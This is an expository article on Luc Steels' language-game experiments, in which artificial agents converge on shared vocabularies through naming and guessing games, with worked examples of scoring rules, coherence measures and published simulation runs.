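# Steels' language games and the emergence of shared vocabularies among artificial agents

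## What a language game between artificial agents is

In artificial intelligence, a language game is a scripted exchange in which two programs or robots, called *agents*, use words to reach a goal, usually to pick out one object among several. Luc Steels, a computer scientist at the Free University of Brussels, began running such games in 1995 to study how a vocabulary can arise in a group that starts without one. Each agent has its own memory and cannot read another's. Agents talk in pairs, and each exchange slightly changes their memories before they talk to others. After hundreds or thousands of exchanges, the group mostly uses the same words for the same things.

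Four agents see a red ball, and none has a word for it. When its turn to speak comes, each makes one up from random syllables: *bako*, *tiru*, *mefa*, *solu*. Any of these would work as the shared word, but an agent that hears *tiru* cannot tell whether one other agent uses it or all of them do. Being willing to adapt is not enough, because if the *bako* agent and the *tiru* agent each adopt the other's word, they still use different words. An observer who could see all four memories could pick one word at once, but the agents have no such observer.

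In *How to do experiments in artificial language evolution and why*, Steels asks how a population can converge on a set of names without a prior system, a central authority or telepathy (direct access to another agent's internal states). In an earlier survey, *The synthetic modeling of language origins*, he also says that the group should be open. The vocabulary has to survive as agents come and go and new things to talk about appear.

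### The parts of a game

The fullest description of a game is in Steels (2015), *The Talking Heads experiment*, a book that had circulated as a draft since 1999. Its main game runs as follows.

1. The system draws two agents at random and makes one the *speaker* and the other the *hearer*. Roles change from game to game, so every agent learns to do both.
2. The two agents look at the same few objects, which form the *context*.
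3. The speaker chooses one of these objects, the *topic*, without revealing which.
4. The speaker searches its memory for a word that sets the topic apart from the rest of the context, and utters it. If it has no such word it may invent one.
5. The hearer looks the word up in its own memory and points to the object that fits. (Steels's robots have no arms, so they point by turning a camera.)
6. If the hearer has pointed to the topic, the game succeeds. If it has pointed elsewhere, or does not know the word, the game fails and the speaker points to the topic itself.
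7. Both agents update their memories in the light of the result.

Steels compares a language game to an exchange at a dinner table. Someone asks for the salt, the friend opposite passes the salmon, and the first speaker points and asks again. The correction reaches only one person, so any order in the language must come from a great many such small corrections.

Pointing also leaves the meaning of a new word ambiguous. If the topic is a red square on the left of the scene, the word could mean "red", "square" or "left". Many experiments avoid this problem by giving the hearer the intended meaning directly. Steels uses the name *naming game* only for that simpler case and calls the harder one the *guessing game*. Zuidema and Westermann (2001), in *Towards Formal Models of Embodiment and Self-organization of Language*, observed that most models until then had given the hearer the meaning. Other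 authors distinguish the two games differently, so it is worth checking what the hearer gets to see in each experiment.

The same paper divides any language game into a representation of what an agent knows, a protocol for the interaction and a learning rule. In the early models the representation is a table of words and meanings, and later versions add a score to each link between them. The experimenter always supplies the protocol, so Steels's agents do not have to discover turn-taking or pointing. They also always cooperate, and in the Talking Heads experiment every word arrives without error. A successful run therefore shows how a vocabulary can form among agents that already take turns, point and cooperate, but not how they came to do so.

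### Wittgenstein and Lewis

The term comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who brings the stone. The words get their meaning from their role in this activity, and he called the words and the actions around them, taken together, a language game. Steels's *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (1996), which reports the 1995 experiment, cites him for the view that linguistic behaviour is a series of such games. Steels adopted Wittgenstein's unit of study, an exchange between participants in a shared situation, with a purpose that it can achieve or miss.

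Wittgenstein's assistant has already learnt which stone to bring at each call, whereas Steels's agents have to invent the calls. Wittgenstein also stressed how many different things people do with words, but Steels studied almost entirely one of them, identifying an object, because a controlled experiment needs a narrow task. Steels's results do not depend on whether Wittgenstein was right about meaning.

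David Lewis, another philosopher, had posed a closely related problem in *Convention* (1969). In Lewis's signalling game, a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both gain if the act suits the state. With *n* states and *n* signals there are *n*! (*n* factorial) perfect codes, which comes to two codes when *n* is 2 and 3,628,800 when *n* is 10. The payoffs are the same under each of these codes, so the players' common interest does not determine which one to use.

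Lewis explained how people settle on one of these codes by explicit agreement, by precedent or because one option stands out, and how they then keep to it because each expects the others to do so. Steels's agents form no expectations about what others expect. Each agent keeps a record of words and changes it by a fixed rule. The question is whether this is enough for a whole population, meeting in random pairs, to settle on a shared code.

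### Self-organisation

Steels's answer is *self-organisation*, the appearance of order across a whole system from local interactions with no controller. His usual example is the ant path, which he takes from the work of the biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg. An ant looking for food wanders more or less at random. When it finds some, it carries the food home and lays down a chemical called a pheromone on the way. The pheromone attracts other ants, which find the same food and lay down more. Soon a column of ants is following a path that none of them planned. The path survives if an experimenter removes individual ants, but it disappears when the food runs out and the pheromone evaporates.

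*Language as a complex adaptive system* (Steels, 2000) describes a feedback loop between use and success, in which a word that succeeds gains strength in the agents' memories, so they use it more, more agents learn it, and it succeeds more often. Suppose that six of ten agents use word A for the ball, four use word B, and each understands only its own word. An A speaker has nine possible hearers, five of whom use A, so it succeeds in 5/9 of its games, or 56%. A B speaker succeeds in 3/9, or 33%. If failure makes an agent more likely to change its word, a B user is more likely to switch than an A user. Once one B user has switched to A, the success rates are 67% and 22%, and the gap widens with each further switch. If the agents are split five to five, neither word has an advantage, and chance determines which one takes the lead.

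The comparison with ants is imperfect in two ways. Any passing ant can smell the pheromone on the ground, but each agent stores the strength of a word in its own memory and can influence the others only through conversation. Ants with two sources of food also settle on the nearer one, the better choice, because its trail builds up faster. Invented names don't differ in quality, so a second run from the same start may well produce a different common word.

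### Success and coherence

Experimenters use two measures to track a group's progress toward a shared vocabulary. *Communicative success* is the share of games in which the hearer identifies the speaker's topic. *Coherence* is the degree to which agents prefer the same word for the same meaning. Experimenters can measure success from the agents' behaviour, but to measure coherence they usually inspect every agent's memory, which the agents themselves cannot do.

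Success in the games and agreement on words tend to rise together, but agents can succeed in every game while still using different words. Steels gives the example of a British speaker who says *pavement* and an American who says *sidewalk*. Each understands the other, so every game between them succeeds. Having several words for one meaning is called *synonymy*, and it is hard to avoid when agents invent words without knowing that others already have one. In one simulation that Steels describes, ten agents had ten objects to name and learned every word they heard. They reached complete success while holding about 45 words. Complete success also removes one pressure toward uniformity, because agents no longer experience the failed games that would lead them to give up minority words.

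Coherence can also be higher than success. This often happens in the early games, because a hearer who learns a word in a failed game brings its vocabulary closer to the group's before it has understood anyone. *Homonymy*, in which one word has several meanings, can produce a more lasting gap. If every agent calls both the ball and the cup *bako*, they agree perfectly on the word for each, but a hearer who faces both objects can only guess which one the speaker means.

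Steels measures coherence by finding the most popular word for each meaning, taking the share of agents who prefer it, and averaging over meanings. In a run with 20 agents and 20 meanings, coherence was 0.835 after 3,000 games. For the ten agents above, with one meaning, it is 0.6. Coherence could also be measured as the probability that two different agents, drawn at random, prefer the same word. Of the 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of these ten agents, 6 × 5 = 30 agree on A and 4 × 3 = 12 agree on B, so the probability is 42/90, or about 0.47.

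| Six agents prefer A, four prefer B | Each understands only its own word | Each understands both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular word | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance that two different agents prefer the same word | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Communicative success | 0.47 | 1.00 |

A paper that gives 0.60 and a paper that gives 0.47 may therefore be describing the same population. No formula converts one figure into the other. If the four agents outside the majority had four different words instead of sharing B, the top share would still be 0.60, but the chance of agreement would fall to 30/90, or 0.33. The two scales also start at different points. When ten agents have ten different words, the most popular word has a share of 0.1, while the chance that a pair agrees is zero.

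Later in the same book, Steels uses a second measure of coherence, which counts the words that agents actually utter over a series of games. The more often an agent speaks, the more it affects this measure.

Success has its variants as well. Steels plots a running average over recent games, in one case ten at a time, so the curve moves in steps of a tenth and depends on who happened to meet. Zuidema and Westermann, in *Evolution of an Optimal Lexicon under Constraints from Embodiment*, compute an expected value from the memories of all the agents. In the simplest case, with no noise and no credit for near misses, their measure is

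C = 1 / (|M| · N(N − 1)) × Σ Sᵢ(f|m) · Rⱼ(m|f)

Here N is the number of agents and |M| is the number of meanings. Sᵢ(f|m) is the probability that agent *i* says word *f* for meaning *m*, and Rⱼ(m|f) is the probability that agent *j* takes *f* to mean *m*. The sum runs over all meanings, all words and all ordered pairs of different agents. For the ten agents, the sum is 42 if each understands one word and 90 if each understands both, which gives the last row of the table. The full version also allows for misheard words and gives partial credit for a meaning close to the right one, so its values are not on the same scale as a plain count of successful games.

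### Rival explanations

When Steels began, the best-known account of the origin of language was that of Noam Chomsky and his school, who hold that grammar is innate and that a child learning a language sets a limited number of switches in a universal grammar it already has. Steels presented self-organisation as the alternative, but his early games bear on that dispute only indirectly. Agents in these games agree on names, whereas Chomsky's thesis concerns grammar, and nobody supposes that children inherit particular words.

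The closer alternatives to language games were computer simulations in which signals evolve genetically. In Bruce MacLennan's 1991 simulation, each agent was born with a table that paired signals with situations. One agent saw a situation and emitted the matching signal from its table, and another tried to predict the situation from the signal alone. Correct predictions improved an agent's chances of survival, and the young inherited a mixture of their parents' tables, with occasional mutations. According to Steels's survey, average fitness in a population of 100 rose 50-fold through evolution alone, and 150-fold when agents could also correct their tables after a mistake. A 1993 abstract by MacLennan, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, gives lower figures, with fitness growing about 26 times faster with communication than without it, and about 100 times faster when agents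 could also learn. Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer's simulation, also from 1991, tied the reward more directly to reproduction by having signals help agents find a mate.

Steels objects to genetic models of vocabulary for two reasons. The first is that human vocabularies differ too much and change too fast for genes to carry them, which is hard to dispute. The second is that such models often compute an agent's fitness from how similar its lexicon is to everyone else's, which requires a view of the whole population and selects directly for the desired result. This second objection does not apply to MacLennan's simulation as Steels describes it, since fitness there came from correct predictions. Agents in that simulation already had a table linking signals to situations, and in one version they revised it after a failure. But they inherited the table's contents, whereas the agents in Steels's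 1995 experiment started with no words and made up names for one another and for directions.

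## The 1995 experiment in which agents invented words for each other and for directions

Steels has a doctorate in linguistics, but he came to language games through robots. In 1985 he turned from programming intelligence by hand to asking how it might originate in a machine that has to cope with its surroundings. He recalls that he and his students in Brussels built small robots from Lego bricks, motors and rechargeable batteries. Most drove on wheels, but one was shaped like a fish and swam in the university pool.

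Steels and David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford, also built an enclosure in which robots had to work for their energy. The robots could recharge at a station, but lamps inside black cylinders drew on the same supply, and a robot had to push against a cylinder to dim its lamp. The robots learned to avoid obstacles and recharge themselves, and visitors could watch them help each other or compete. Critics saw little more than the intelligence of a rat in the robots' behaviour, and Steels concedes that they were right. The robots still could not hold a conversation or solve problems as an expert would, and conventional programs with hand-written knowledge did far better at tasks that required cognition.

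In the summer of 1995, Steels had two ideas while he was a visiting researcher at Sony's Computer Science Laboratory in Tokyo. The first was that the robots lacked language. If people reach higher cognition through language, with the help of a community of speakers, machines might have to do the same. The second was that theories of how order arises in complex systems, which he had already applied to ant paths, might explain where language comes from. He could test the second idea in simulation, without robots.

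### Agents on a grid

In the simulation that *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* describes, agents stand on a two-dimensional grid and all face north. They talk only about one another. An agent can identify another by its name or by where it stands, and for the second purpose Steels built six spatial relations into every agent. If the viewer is at (x, y) and the object at (x′, y′), the relations are these:

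| North or south of the viewer | Condition | West or east of the viewer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| front | y′ > y | left | x′ < x |
| side | y′ = y | straight | x′ = x |
| behind | y′ < y | right | x′ > x |

Every object satisfies one relation from each half of the table. Together, the two relations give one of eight directions, and the ninth combination, side and straight, is the viewer's own position. Direction words are useless without names, because an agent in front of a-2 may be behind a-4. A speaker therefore names the agent whose viewpoint applies before describing a position.

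Steels calls a complete exchange a dialogue and divides it into four stages: initiation, communication, reply and confirmation. In one example, from a group that already has a language, agent a-2 begins by pointing at agent a-4. It then says *fa ze ge*, which is its own name followed by the words for "front" and "left". a-4 works out that it is the agent to the front left of a-2 and replies *jo*, its own name. a-2 answers "yes".

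The pointing here comes before the first word, whereas in the later guessing game it comes only after a failure. Once the agents share enough words, they can skip the pointing, but a description may then fit several agents. In another dialogue, a-4 says the topic is behind it to the right, where four agents stand. Its partner, a-5, asks whether a-4 means a-5, and a-4 says no. Next, a-5 asks about the agents to its own front right, which rules out two more. Only a-2 is left, and a-5 checks by saying its name.

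The program randomly selects the two agents, the topic, whether the dialogue starts with pointing, and whether the speaker uses a name or a description. Each dialogue consists of several shorter steps called conversations, in which one agent is the speaker and the other the hearer. Agents change their vocabularies after conversations.

### How an agent changed a word

Each agent in this experiment has at most one word for each meaning and at most one meaning for each word. Its lexicon records which words and meanings are linked, but not how strongly.

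An agent that calls a-25 *bu* cannot also remember that others call it *bi*, so it does not understand them when they use that word. The two measures introduced earlier therefore cannot differ as they do in the *pavement* and *sidewalk* case, where every exchange succeeds although the speakers prefer different words.

After a conversation, the agents record success or failure as follows.

- If the hearer does not know the word, the success is 0. A hearer who already knows the intended meaning, for instance because the speaker has pointed, then adopts the word, provided that it has no other word for that meaning and no other meaning for that word.
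- If the hearer knows the word and expected the meaning it has for it, the success is 1.
- If the hearer knows the word but expected a different meaning, the conversation has no effect. The hearer cannot tell whether it misread the situation or has the wrong meaning for the word.
- If the hearer knows the word and had no expectation, the agents assume success and record a 1.
- If the speaker has no word, it says nothing, and it may create one.

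Under the fourth rule, a hearer with no expectation could take the word to mean something quite different and still record a success. The rules don't use the "yes" or "no" at the end of the dialogue to correct this. This did no visible harm in the run Steels reports, where none of the printed vocabularies contains a word with two meanings.

An agent does not reconsider a word after each failure. It waits until it has used the link five times, takes the average success *s* over those uses, and changes the link with a probability given by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

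P(change) = 1 / (1 + e^(k · tan 80° · (s − 0.49)))

The formula is damaged in the digitised article, and it is unclear whether *k* is 1 or 4. The two readings give these probabilities:

| Average success *s* | P(change) if *k* = 1 | P(change) if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
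| 1 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Five uses that each count as 0 or 1 can't average exactly 0.5, so that row only marks the middle of the curve. Steels writes that a link with complete success should "obviously" stay as it is and that one with no success should change. This fits the steeper curve better, but the choice makes little difference to how the experiment works. With either curve, an agent tends to keep a word that succeeds more than half the time and to give up one that succeeds less often.

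The ten agents from the earlier example, six with word A and four with word B, show how this favours the majority. A speaker of A succeeds in 5/9 of its games and a speaker of B in 3/9. Counting only the games in which an agent speaks, the probability of a change after five uses is 39% for an A user and 76% for a B user if *k* is 4, and 43% and 67% if *k* is 1. Agents in the smaller group record more failures and so change their word more often, even though no agent knows which group is larger.

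The replacement is the word used in the latest conversation. If the speaker had no word to use, the agent invents one with a probability of 0.05, or once in every 20 opportunities on average. This leaves time for a word from elsewhere to reach the agent first, which limits the number of competing words.

Steels had already tried the mechanism in a more abstract form, with ten agents, one meaning and five possible words. The agents used competing words for a while, and then all settled on one. The spatial experiment adds many meanings at once, and the direction words are useful only after the agents have agreed on some of the names.

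### A run with five agents

The published run has five agents, a-21 to a-25, and therefore eleven meanings: five names and six relations. Nearly all the early dialogues failed. The first word was *mi*, which a-21 invented in dialogue 30 as a name for a-25. Dialogue 230 was the first to succeed, with a-23 and a-24 both using *ga* for a-22. By then *ga* had spread to three agents through failed dialogues.

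*A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* prints the whole group's vocabulary at three points. Six of the eleven meanings developed as follows, with the number of agents using each word:

| Meaning | After 200 conversations | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a-21 | no word | *ti* 5 | *ti* 5 |
| a-22 | *ga* 3 | *ga* 4 | *ga* 5 |
| a-25 | *bi* 2, *le* 1, *ju* 1, *mi* 1 | *bu* 1, *bi* 1, *le* 1 | *bu* 3, *bi* 2 |
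| front | *zi* 1 | *xo* 3, *zi* 1 | *xo* 5 |
| right | no word | no word | *xe* 5 |
| side | no word | *ku* 1 | *va* 3, *ku* 2 |

After 1,000 conversations, all five agents agreed on words for eight of the eleven meanings. Four of them shared a word for "left" and the fifth had none, while "side" and a-25 still had two words each. The three vocabularies score 0.18, 0.44 and 0.91 on the measure of coherence from Steels's later book, if an agent without a word is counted as disagreeing.

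Communicative success reached 80% or more after about 1,000 conversations. This is consistent with the printed vocabulary, in which two different agents have the same word for a given meaning with probability 0.85. The last meaning took about 3,000 conversations to settle, partly because a word can change only when its meaning comes up in conversation.

Rival inventions seem to slow agreement more than a late start does, although this is a single run and chance plays a large part in it. The first word, *mi*, had disappeared by the 500th conversation, and even its inventor had switched to *le*. But *xe*, which a-21 made up for "right" in dialogue 518, had no competitor and was universal by dialogue 1,000. Names followed the same pattern. No agent had a name for a-21 after 200 conversations, but they all had the same one after 500. Agent a-25 had four names early on and still had two at the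 end.

In the printed vocabularies, agents a-24 and a-25 both had a word for a-25 after 200 conversations, but neither had one after 500. The rules cover how an agent replaces a word but not how it loses one. However, Steels writes that an agent adopts the replacement "probabilistically", which may mean that it can drop the old word without adopting the new one.

### Origin and acquisition

Steels then added a sixth agent, a-26, which had no vocabulary and for which the others had no name. After 300 more conversations, it used the group's word for eight of the eleven existing meanings. It had no word yet for "side" or for a-24, and it used its own word for a-21. Three of the six agents, including a-26 itself, had begun to call the newcomer *re*.

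Average success hardly changed when a-26 joined the group. A newcomer to a group of six is in a third of all random pairs, so either a-26 learned quickly or the plotted average smoothed out a brief dip.

Steels concludes from this that language acquisition needs no separate mechanism, because the process that forms a vocabulary also explains how a new agent learns it. The experiment supports him for the words themselves. He didn't change the rules when a-26 arrived, and they apply to a newcomer's invention as they do to any other minority word. Nobody understood the newcomer's own word for a-21, so that word had a success of 0 and a probability of change of at least 94%. An established agent who said *ti* failed only with a-26, one of its five possible hearers, so its word had a success of about 0.8 and a probability of change of at most 15%. The same difference had driven out the losing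 words when the group was forming its vocabulary.

The claim is much weaker for language as a whole, because a-26 could already tell front from behind and left from right when it arrived, and it divided space exactly as the others did. Every agent has the same definition of each relation from the start. A relation enters an agent's list of meanings only when it first comes up in a conversation, which Steels describes as meanings spreading through the group. A child, by contrast, has to learn which distinctions its language makes as well as which words express them.

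The newcomer also got help with matching words to meanings. When a speaker points at a topic and describes its position, the hearer works out the two relations and expects a word for each, so it does not have to work out whether a new word means "left", "behind" or the name of the agent standing there. This help distinguishes a naming game from a guessing game. The experiment therefore shows one mechanism for inventing and learning labels, but not whether it would also work for agents that have to form their own meanings, as Steels's robots later did.

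In *A perceptual grounded self-organising lexicon in robotic agents*, a master's thesis that Steels supervised, Vogt (1997) tried to repeat the experiment with robots, building the spatial vocabulary on the Lego vehicles in Brussels. The simulation told agents which objects were around them, but Vogt's robots first had to recognise the objects with light and infrared sensors. They also could not detect which way another robot was facing, so they could not work out what was on the other robot's left unless the two first stood face to face. This problem does not arise on the simulated grid, where all agents face north. Vogt ran out of time and completed only games with names.

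The other limit is how fast newcomers arrive. The 1995 run added one agent to five that already agreed. In his 1997 survey, Steels reports two simulations of 500,000 interactions each, in which agents named one another and the population varied between 50 and 90. The vocabulary survived slow turnover, but with faster turnover communicative success sometimes fell to zero before it recovered. A newcomer can learn from the group only while most of the group still agrees, and in these simulations each arrival also gave every other agent a new name to learn.

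According to the same survey, Steels accepts that general cognitive, perceptual and motor abilities are innate, and rejects only a special organ for language. A run with built-in perception is compatible with that position, but it does not test grammar, because word order carries no meaning in these dialogues.

### Graded scores and lateral inhibition

The procedure in the 1995 article *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* lacks two features that became standard in the naming game, although later authors often cite the article for them. The first is a score on each link between a word and a meaning, which rises and falls with experience. The article's agents do track average success over five uses, but only to decide whether to change the word. The second is *lateral inhibition*, in which an agent that succeeds with one word also lowers the scores of competing words. The article's agents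 could not do this because each stored only one word per meaning.

An agent that replaces *bi* with *bu* forgets *bi*, and if the group settles on *bi*, the agent must learn it again from someone else. If it kept several scored words in memory, it could return to *bi* by itself. It could also understand a partner who still says *bi*, so agents could communicate successfully before they all used the same word.

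The article briefly mentions other experiments that used a different method. Each agent recorded how often it had used each word for a meaning and how often the word had succeeded, and when speaking it preferred the most successful one. Steels calls this method simpler and says that it produces the same self-organisation. It requires an agent to remember several words for one meaning, which is a step towards the scored lexicons of the following years. However, it involves no lateral inhibition, because a success with one word leaves the records of the other words unchanged.

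## The naming game with a table of scores, 1996 to 1998

*A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* allowed only one word per meaning. The naming game, which Steels introduced in 1996, allows a meaning to have several words and a word to have several meanings. Each agent keeps these links in a table and uses a record of past games to choose among them.

### The association table

An *association table* has a row for each meaning and a column for each word that the agent knows. The number in a cell, the *association score*, gives the strength of the link between that meaning and that word. In the Talking Heads book, Steels gives this example, where a dash means that the agent has no link:

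| | *pama* | *limiri* | *zapo* | *coba* | *wabidu* | *bila* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.1 |
| large | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | – | 0.3 | – |

To speak, an agent reads along a row. This one has four synonyms for "dark" and says *pama*, which has the highest score. To interpret a word, it reads down a column. *Pama* is a homonym linked to both "dark" and "large", and the agent takes it to mean "dark" because 0.8 is more than 0.5. A 1995 agent could have at most one link in each row and each column, for instance *pama* for "dark" and *limiri* for "large". With those links, it could not also store *coba*. The agent with the table says *pama* but still understands a partner who says *coba*.

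An agent uses the same table to speak and to listen, but it can use a word for one meaning and understand it as another. If the score for "large" and *pama* were 0.9, the agent would still say *pama* for "dark", since no other word in the row for "dark" scores higher. But it would take *pama* to mean "large" when another agent said it. Nothing in the table prevents this, so the rules for changing the scores have to correct it.

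### From counts to scores

The naming game first appeared in *Self-Organizing Vocabularies* (Steels, 1997), a paper for a 1996 conference in Nara, Japan. At this stage, agents kept the counts of uses and successes that the 1995 article had briefly described. These counts still appear in an early draft of a later article by Steels.

A success rate calculated from counts changes slowly when the group changes its habits. Suppose an agent has used *bako* 100 times and succeeded 80 times, and the others then switch to *tiru*. Ten failures in a row lower its success rate with *bako* only from 80% to 73%.

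The published version of the article, *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Steels, 1998), replaces the two counts with a single score between 0 and 1. A success raises the score by a fixed step, typically 0.1, and certain failures lower it by the same amount. With a step of 0.1, ten such failures take a link from 1 to 0, however often it succeeded before. After a success, the agent also lowers the scores of competing links (lateral inhibition). Steels compares this to a Kohonen network, a neural network in which units compete to respond to an input, but here every change is the same size.

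Scores lead to agreement only if speakers use them in the right way. Kaplan (1999), in *Dynamiques de l'auto-organisation lexicale*, compares three simple games in which 100 agents have two names for one object, and half the agents start with each name.

- If the hearer always adopts the speaker's name, the two groups grow and shrink at random until one name happens to take over. With ten times as many agents, this takes about 107 times as many games.
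- If the hearer adds to the score of each name it hears, and speakers always use the name with the highest score, one name soon wins. With ten times as many agents, this takes about 25 times as many games.
- If speakers choose names in proportion to their scores, so that scores of 6 and 4 lead to a 60:40 split in use, neither name wins in the runs Kaplan shows. A population that starts with a 90:10 split stays close to it.

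In the last game, each agent learns how common the two names are and then uses them in the same proportions. If speakers instead always use the name with the highest score, an agent that has heard one name in 60% of its games uses that name every time it speaks, so a small lead grows.

### How the hearer interprets a word

A game in the 1998 model begins with the speaker choosing a topic, pointing to it and saying the word with the highest score in that row. The pointing may be vague and the hearer may mishear the word, so the hearer combines three numbers:

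- The *object score* measures how likely each object is to be the topic. The objects lie on a grid, and an object at distance *d* from the topic has a score of 1 / (1 + (*d*/α)²), so the topic itself scores 1 and an object at distance α scores 0.5.
- The *word-form score* measures how close each word the hearer knows is to the word it heard. It has the same formula, with a distance between words in place of the distance on the grid.
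- The association score comes from the hearer's own table.

Steels writes that a larger α makes the pointing sharper, but in the printed formula it makes the pointing vaguer, because distant objects then score higher.

The hearer adds the three numbers for each combination of object and word, and chooses the object with the highest total. In *An architecture for evolving robust shared communication systems in noisy environments*, Kaplan, Steels and McIntyre work through an example in which the speaker says *mopa* for object M3 and the hearer hears *moba*. Each cell below shows the hearer's association score, followed by the total.

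| Object (object score) | *moba* (word-form score 1.0) | *mopa* (0.5) | *mopo* (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (0.2) | 0.1, total 1.3 | 0.4, total 1.1 | 0.9, total 1.3 |
| M2 (0.1) | 0.3, total 1.4 | 0.1, total 0.7 | 0.2, total 0.5 |
| M3 (0.5) | 0.6, total **2.1** | 0.9, total 1.9 | 0.0, total 0.7 |

The highest total is 2.1, for M3 and *moba*. The speaker said *mopa*, but the game succeeds because the hearer still picks the right object. The hearer then strengthens its link between M3 and *moba*, so a mistake of this kind can keep a variant of a word in use.

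If the pointing is perfectly clear, the word makes no difference to the hearer's choice. The topic then has an object score of 1 and every other object has 0. For the word as heard, the topic's total is at least 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and any other object's total is at most 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so another object can tie with the topic but cannot score higher.

### How a game changes the two tables

Suppose that the speaker and hearer have these scores for two objects and three words:

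| | *bako* | *tiru* | *mefa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, ball | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Speaker, cup | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hearer, ball | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hearer, cup | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |

The speaker wants the ball and says *bako*. The hearer hears the word correctly and considers no others. It gives the ball an object score of 1.0 and the nearby cup 0.8. The totals are 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the ball and 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.2 for the cup, so the hearer chooses the ball and the game succeeds.

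Both agents now raise their score for *bako* and the ball by 0.1. The speaker also lowers the score of its other word for the ball, *tiru*, from 0.4 to 0.3, while the hearer lowers the score of the other meaning of *bako*, the cup, from 0.4 to 0.3. Agents take turns in the two roles, so each one weakens synonyms when it speaks and homonyms when it listens.

The hearer still prefers *tiru* for the ball, with a score of 0.7 against 0.6 for *bako*. If it hears *bako* in two more successful games, that word's score would rise to 0.8 and the agent would prefer it. If the agent meanwhile speaks and succeeds with *tiru*, *tiru* gains 0.1 and *bako* loses 0.1. The Talking Heads book also mentions a stronger form of lateral inhibition, in which both agents lower the scores of synonyms and homonyms after a success. The hearer's score for *tiru* would then fall immediately to 0.6, the same as its score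 for *bako*.

If the speaker has no word for the topic, the game fails, and the speaker may invent a word with a fixed probability. A hearer that does not know a word may add it to its table, also with a fixed probability, and link it to the object with the highest object score. According to Steels, the exact probabilities do not matter as long as they are above zero, and the game also works if agents always invent and adopt words.

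The remaining kind of failure is a mismatch, in which the hearer picks the wrong object. In the example, this happens if the hearer misreads the pointing and gives the cup an object score of 1.0 and the ball 0.8. The cup then wins by 2.4 to 2.3. The 1998 article by Steels and another paper of that year, by Steels and Kaplan, in *Spontaneous Lexicon Change*, have different rules for what follows:

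| Link | Before the game | After a success | After a mismatch (Steels) | After a mismatch (Steels and Kaplan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker, ball–*bako* | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Speaker, ball–*tiru* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Speaker, cup–*bako* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Speaker, cup–*mefa* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Hearer, ball–*bako* | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hearer, ball–*tiru* | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
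| Hearer, cup–*bako* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hearer, cup–*mefa* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under Steels and Kaplan's rule, each agent lowers only the link it used. The rule printed in Steels's article has both agents lower all their links to the object that the hearer wrongly chose. The speaker then leaves its link between *bako* and the ball at 0.6, although that word has just failed, and weakens its link between *mefa* and the cup, a link neither agent used. The printed rule may contain a notation error, since the Talking Heads book gives the same rule as Steels and Kaplan.

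### A run with twenty agents and twenty objects

Steels prints short extracts from a run in which 20 agents named 20 objects. All six games from number 500 to 505 failed, four because the speaker had no word and two because the hearer did not know the word. One of the six games from 994 to 999 succeeded, and so did all six from 8,000 to 8,005. The printed failures all came early in the run and happened because an agent lacked a word. None was a mismatch, in which the hearer misunderstands a word it knows.

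The article also lists the most popular word for each object and the share of agents who preferred it. These are six of the objects, with the average for all 20:

| Object | After 500 games | After about 1,000 | After about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o15 | *beke* 0.50 | *beke* 0.70 | *beke* 1.00 |
| o19 | *butu* 0.50 | *butu* 0.70 | *butu* 1.00 |
| o6 | *gu* 0.15 | *gu* 0.40 | *gu* 0.85 |
| o10 | *gu* 0.25 | *kebi* 0.20 | *ku* 0.80 |
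| o12 | *depe* 0.25 | *depe* 0.35 | *ge* 1.00 |
| o20 | *de* 0.10 | *bopo* 0.20 | *ki* 0.95 |
| Average (coherence) | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.835 |

The last column contains the same figures that the Talking Heads book gives for 3,000 games. The article places them 3,000 games after the previous list, at about game 4,000.

An early lead helped a word but did not guarantee that it would win. Nine of the 18 words that led after 500 games still led after about 4,000, as did 14 of the 20 that led after about 1,000. *Depe* led for o12 in both early lists, yet every agent ended up preferring *ge*. A share of 0.25 is only five agents, and at that stage many of the others had no word to give up. A homonym also disappeared during the run. *Gu* led for both o6 and o10 after 500 games, but later only for o6.

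In the Talking Heads book, success in a population of this size passes 95% after about 5,000 games and reaches 100% after about 10,000. Larger groups need more games in total. Kaplan and colleagues plot populations of 20 to 1,000 and report that a population naming ten objects needs about 150 games per agent to reach full success. This figure is the total number of games divided by the number of agents. Since every game involves two agents, each agent plays about 300.

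If the number of games per agent is constant, ten times as many agents need ten times as many games. Kaplan later found that they needed about 29 times as many. He stopped each run only when every possible exchange would succeed, whereas the earlier curves show average success over recent games. This may explain the difference, because average success can look complete while a few misunderstandings remain.

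### Which parts of the model are necessary

Steels lists five requirements for the naming game: agents must be able to store several links for a word or a meaning, keep a score for each link, invent words, apply lateral inhibition, and get feedback after a failure. He writes that the system does not work if any is missing, but Kaplan's experiments support a weaker claim.

Kaplan gave five agents tables with starting scores of 0 or 1 and counted the games they needed before every possible exchange would succeed. When hearers only added to the score of the link the speaker used, 93 of 100 runs with two meanings and two words had not reached this point after 50,000 games. The agents were only imitating each other, so they copied an ambiguous vocabulary as readily as a useful one.

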